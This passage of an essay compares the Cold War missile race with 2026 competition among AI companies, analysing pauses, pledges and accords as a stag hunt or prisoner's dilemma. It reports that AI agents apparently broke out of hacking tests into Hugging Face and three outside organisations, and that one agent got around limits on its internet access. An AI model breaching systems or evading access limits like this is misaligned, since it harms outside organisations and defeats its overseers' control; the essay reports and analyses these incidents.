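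Hidden capabilities helped to start the missile race, but it continued after the Americans had found out what the Soviets were hiding. Doubt about what the Soviets would build next, the wish for superiority, and the interests of the armed services kept it going. A treaty limiting both sides' future missiles could have dealt with that doubt. The two countries first agreed on such limits in 1972 and relied on satellites to check them. Satellite photographs hadn't stopped the build-up in 1961, but they were useful once both governments wanted a limit.

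### AI companies in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, take it to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Because the two men spoke in public, each knew that the other had heard him.

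A month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a stag hunt would behave this way, because it is willing to slow down but not to fall behind. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also drop the promise, and so would one that had never meant to keep it.

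Until July, people who worried about AI systems escaping from their developers' control had relied mostly on theory and controlled experiments. That month OpenAI found that its agents, which were supposed to stay inside a test of their hacking skills, had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

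Both companies responded separately. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. As Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails and later promised never to "stifle" AI.

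Four kinds of action followed from all this, and none of them committed anyone to a slower pace together with a rival:

| Action | Who took it | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Nothing beyond each company's own decision |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Letting outsiders observe their work |
| White House accord | Six technology companies and the president | Internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal force |
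| Talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | The United States and China | Exchanging information |

The second row comes closest to cooperation between rivals. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and within days Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The exchange suggests that one company's move can lead another to follow when following requires little sacrifice. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have matched a promise to train more slowly, which would require a much larger sacrifice.

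The accord is the only one of the four that includes most of the leading American companies. An auditor could find out whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a company can follow them all and still race. To slow down together, the companies would need to agree on a limit, and a promise that no court can enforce would leave each with the same doubts about its rivals.

### Why the companies did not slow down together

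Fudenberg and Koh's reading that the companies are waiting for each other fits most of what happened. Several leaders said they wanted to slow down, one company dropped a promise that had bound it alone, and OpenAI complained that its pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's next training run was delayed by six weeks, but the median lead in Epoch AI's index lasts only about seven, so a company can lose first place even with a delay that short.

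The same facts fit a prisoner's dilemma almost as well. A company can publicly praise pacing or sign a pledge while planning to race. We could tell the two apart by seeing whether companies joined in or broke away once they could check that all their rivals had slowed, but nobody has run that test.

Disagreement about the danger explains part of the failure more directly. Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and Trump was unwilling to impose one. Neither said he would slow down if others did. As in the earlier example of two companies that put *q* at 0.2 and 0.5, a single unconvinced company can be enough to keep the others racing. The break-ins evidently didn't change either man's mind, perhaps because the harm was limited, or because each company could treat them as faults to fix.

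The pauses may have had little to do with the race. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work after incidents that involved their own systems, and a company with no rivals would do the same to protect its customers and reputation. The pauses show that evidence of danger can change what a company does for a few weeks, but the company may race as hard as before once it has repaired its safeguards.

Critics who see the pacing proposals as regulatory capture would say there was no coordination failure to explain. Regulatory capture explains the enthusiasm for public rules better than it explains the pauses, which put the companies at some disadvantage and did not protect them from smaller rivals. Even sincere companies may have to wait for a government to act, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law.

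The American companies at least have a government that could set a limit for all of them and punish those who break it, but so far it has passed no law that does so. The most prominent cause here is the lack of anyone to enforce a deal, and better information would help only by persuading voters or officials to act.

The United States and China have no such authority above them, and they have received much less information. The break-ins were at American companies, and the Chinese government learned of them from public reports. Neither government can be sure what the other's best unreleased systems can do, or whether the other would keep to a limit. A channel for reporting incidents could help them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't show either government how fast the other was moving, so we can't say from the events of 2026 how they would behave if they knew.

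### Races that information stopped early

We chose these cases because the races were famous and continued after the news arrived, so we can't use them to estimate how often information stops a race. If good information leads both sides not to start, historians have no race to write about. In the first case, this happened on only one side. Germany's scientists and officials judged in 1942 that a bomb would take too much effort, so Germany never entered the race that the Americans thought they were losing.

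The cases also don't show what would have happened without the information. The Americans might have built 3,000 missiles instead of 1,700, and OpenAI might have trained its systems without a break. In each case, several other things changed at about the same time. Germany was losing the war when investigators reached Strasbourg, a new president had just taken office when the missile gap disappeared, and AI was improving month by month throughout 2026. With only three cases, we can't separate the effect of the information from that of everything else.

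In other cases, information did help governments agree. Evidence about skin cancer helped bring about the ozone treaty, and the ability to detect tests from a distance helped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree on the partial test ban in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the ban less than two years after the missile gap disappeared, while both were still adding to their missiles.
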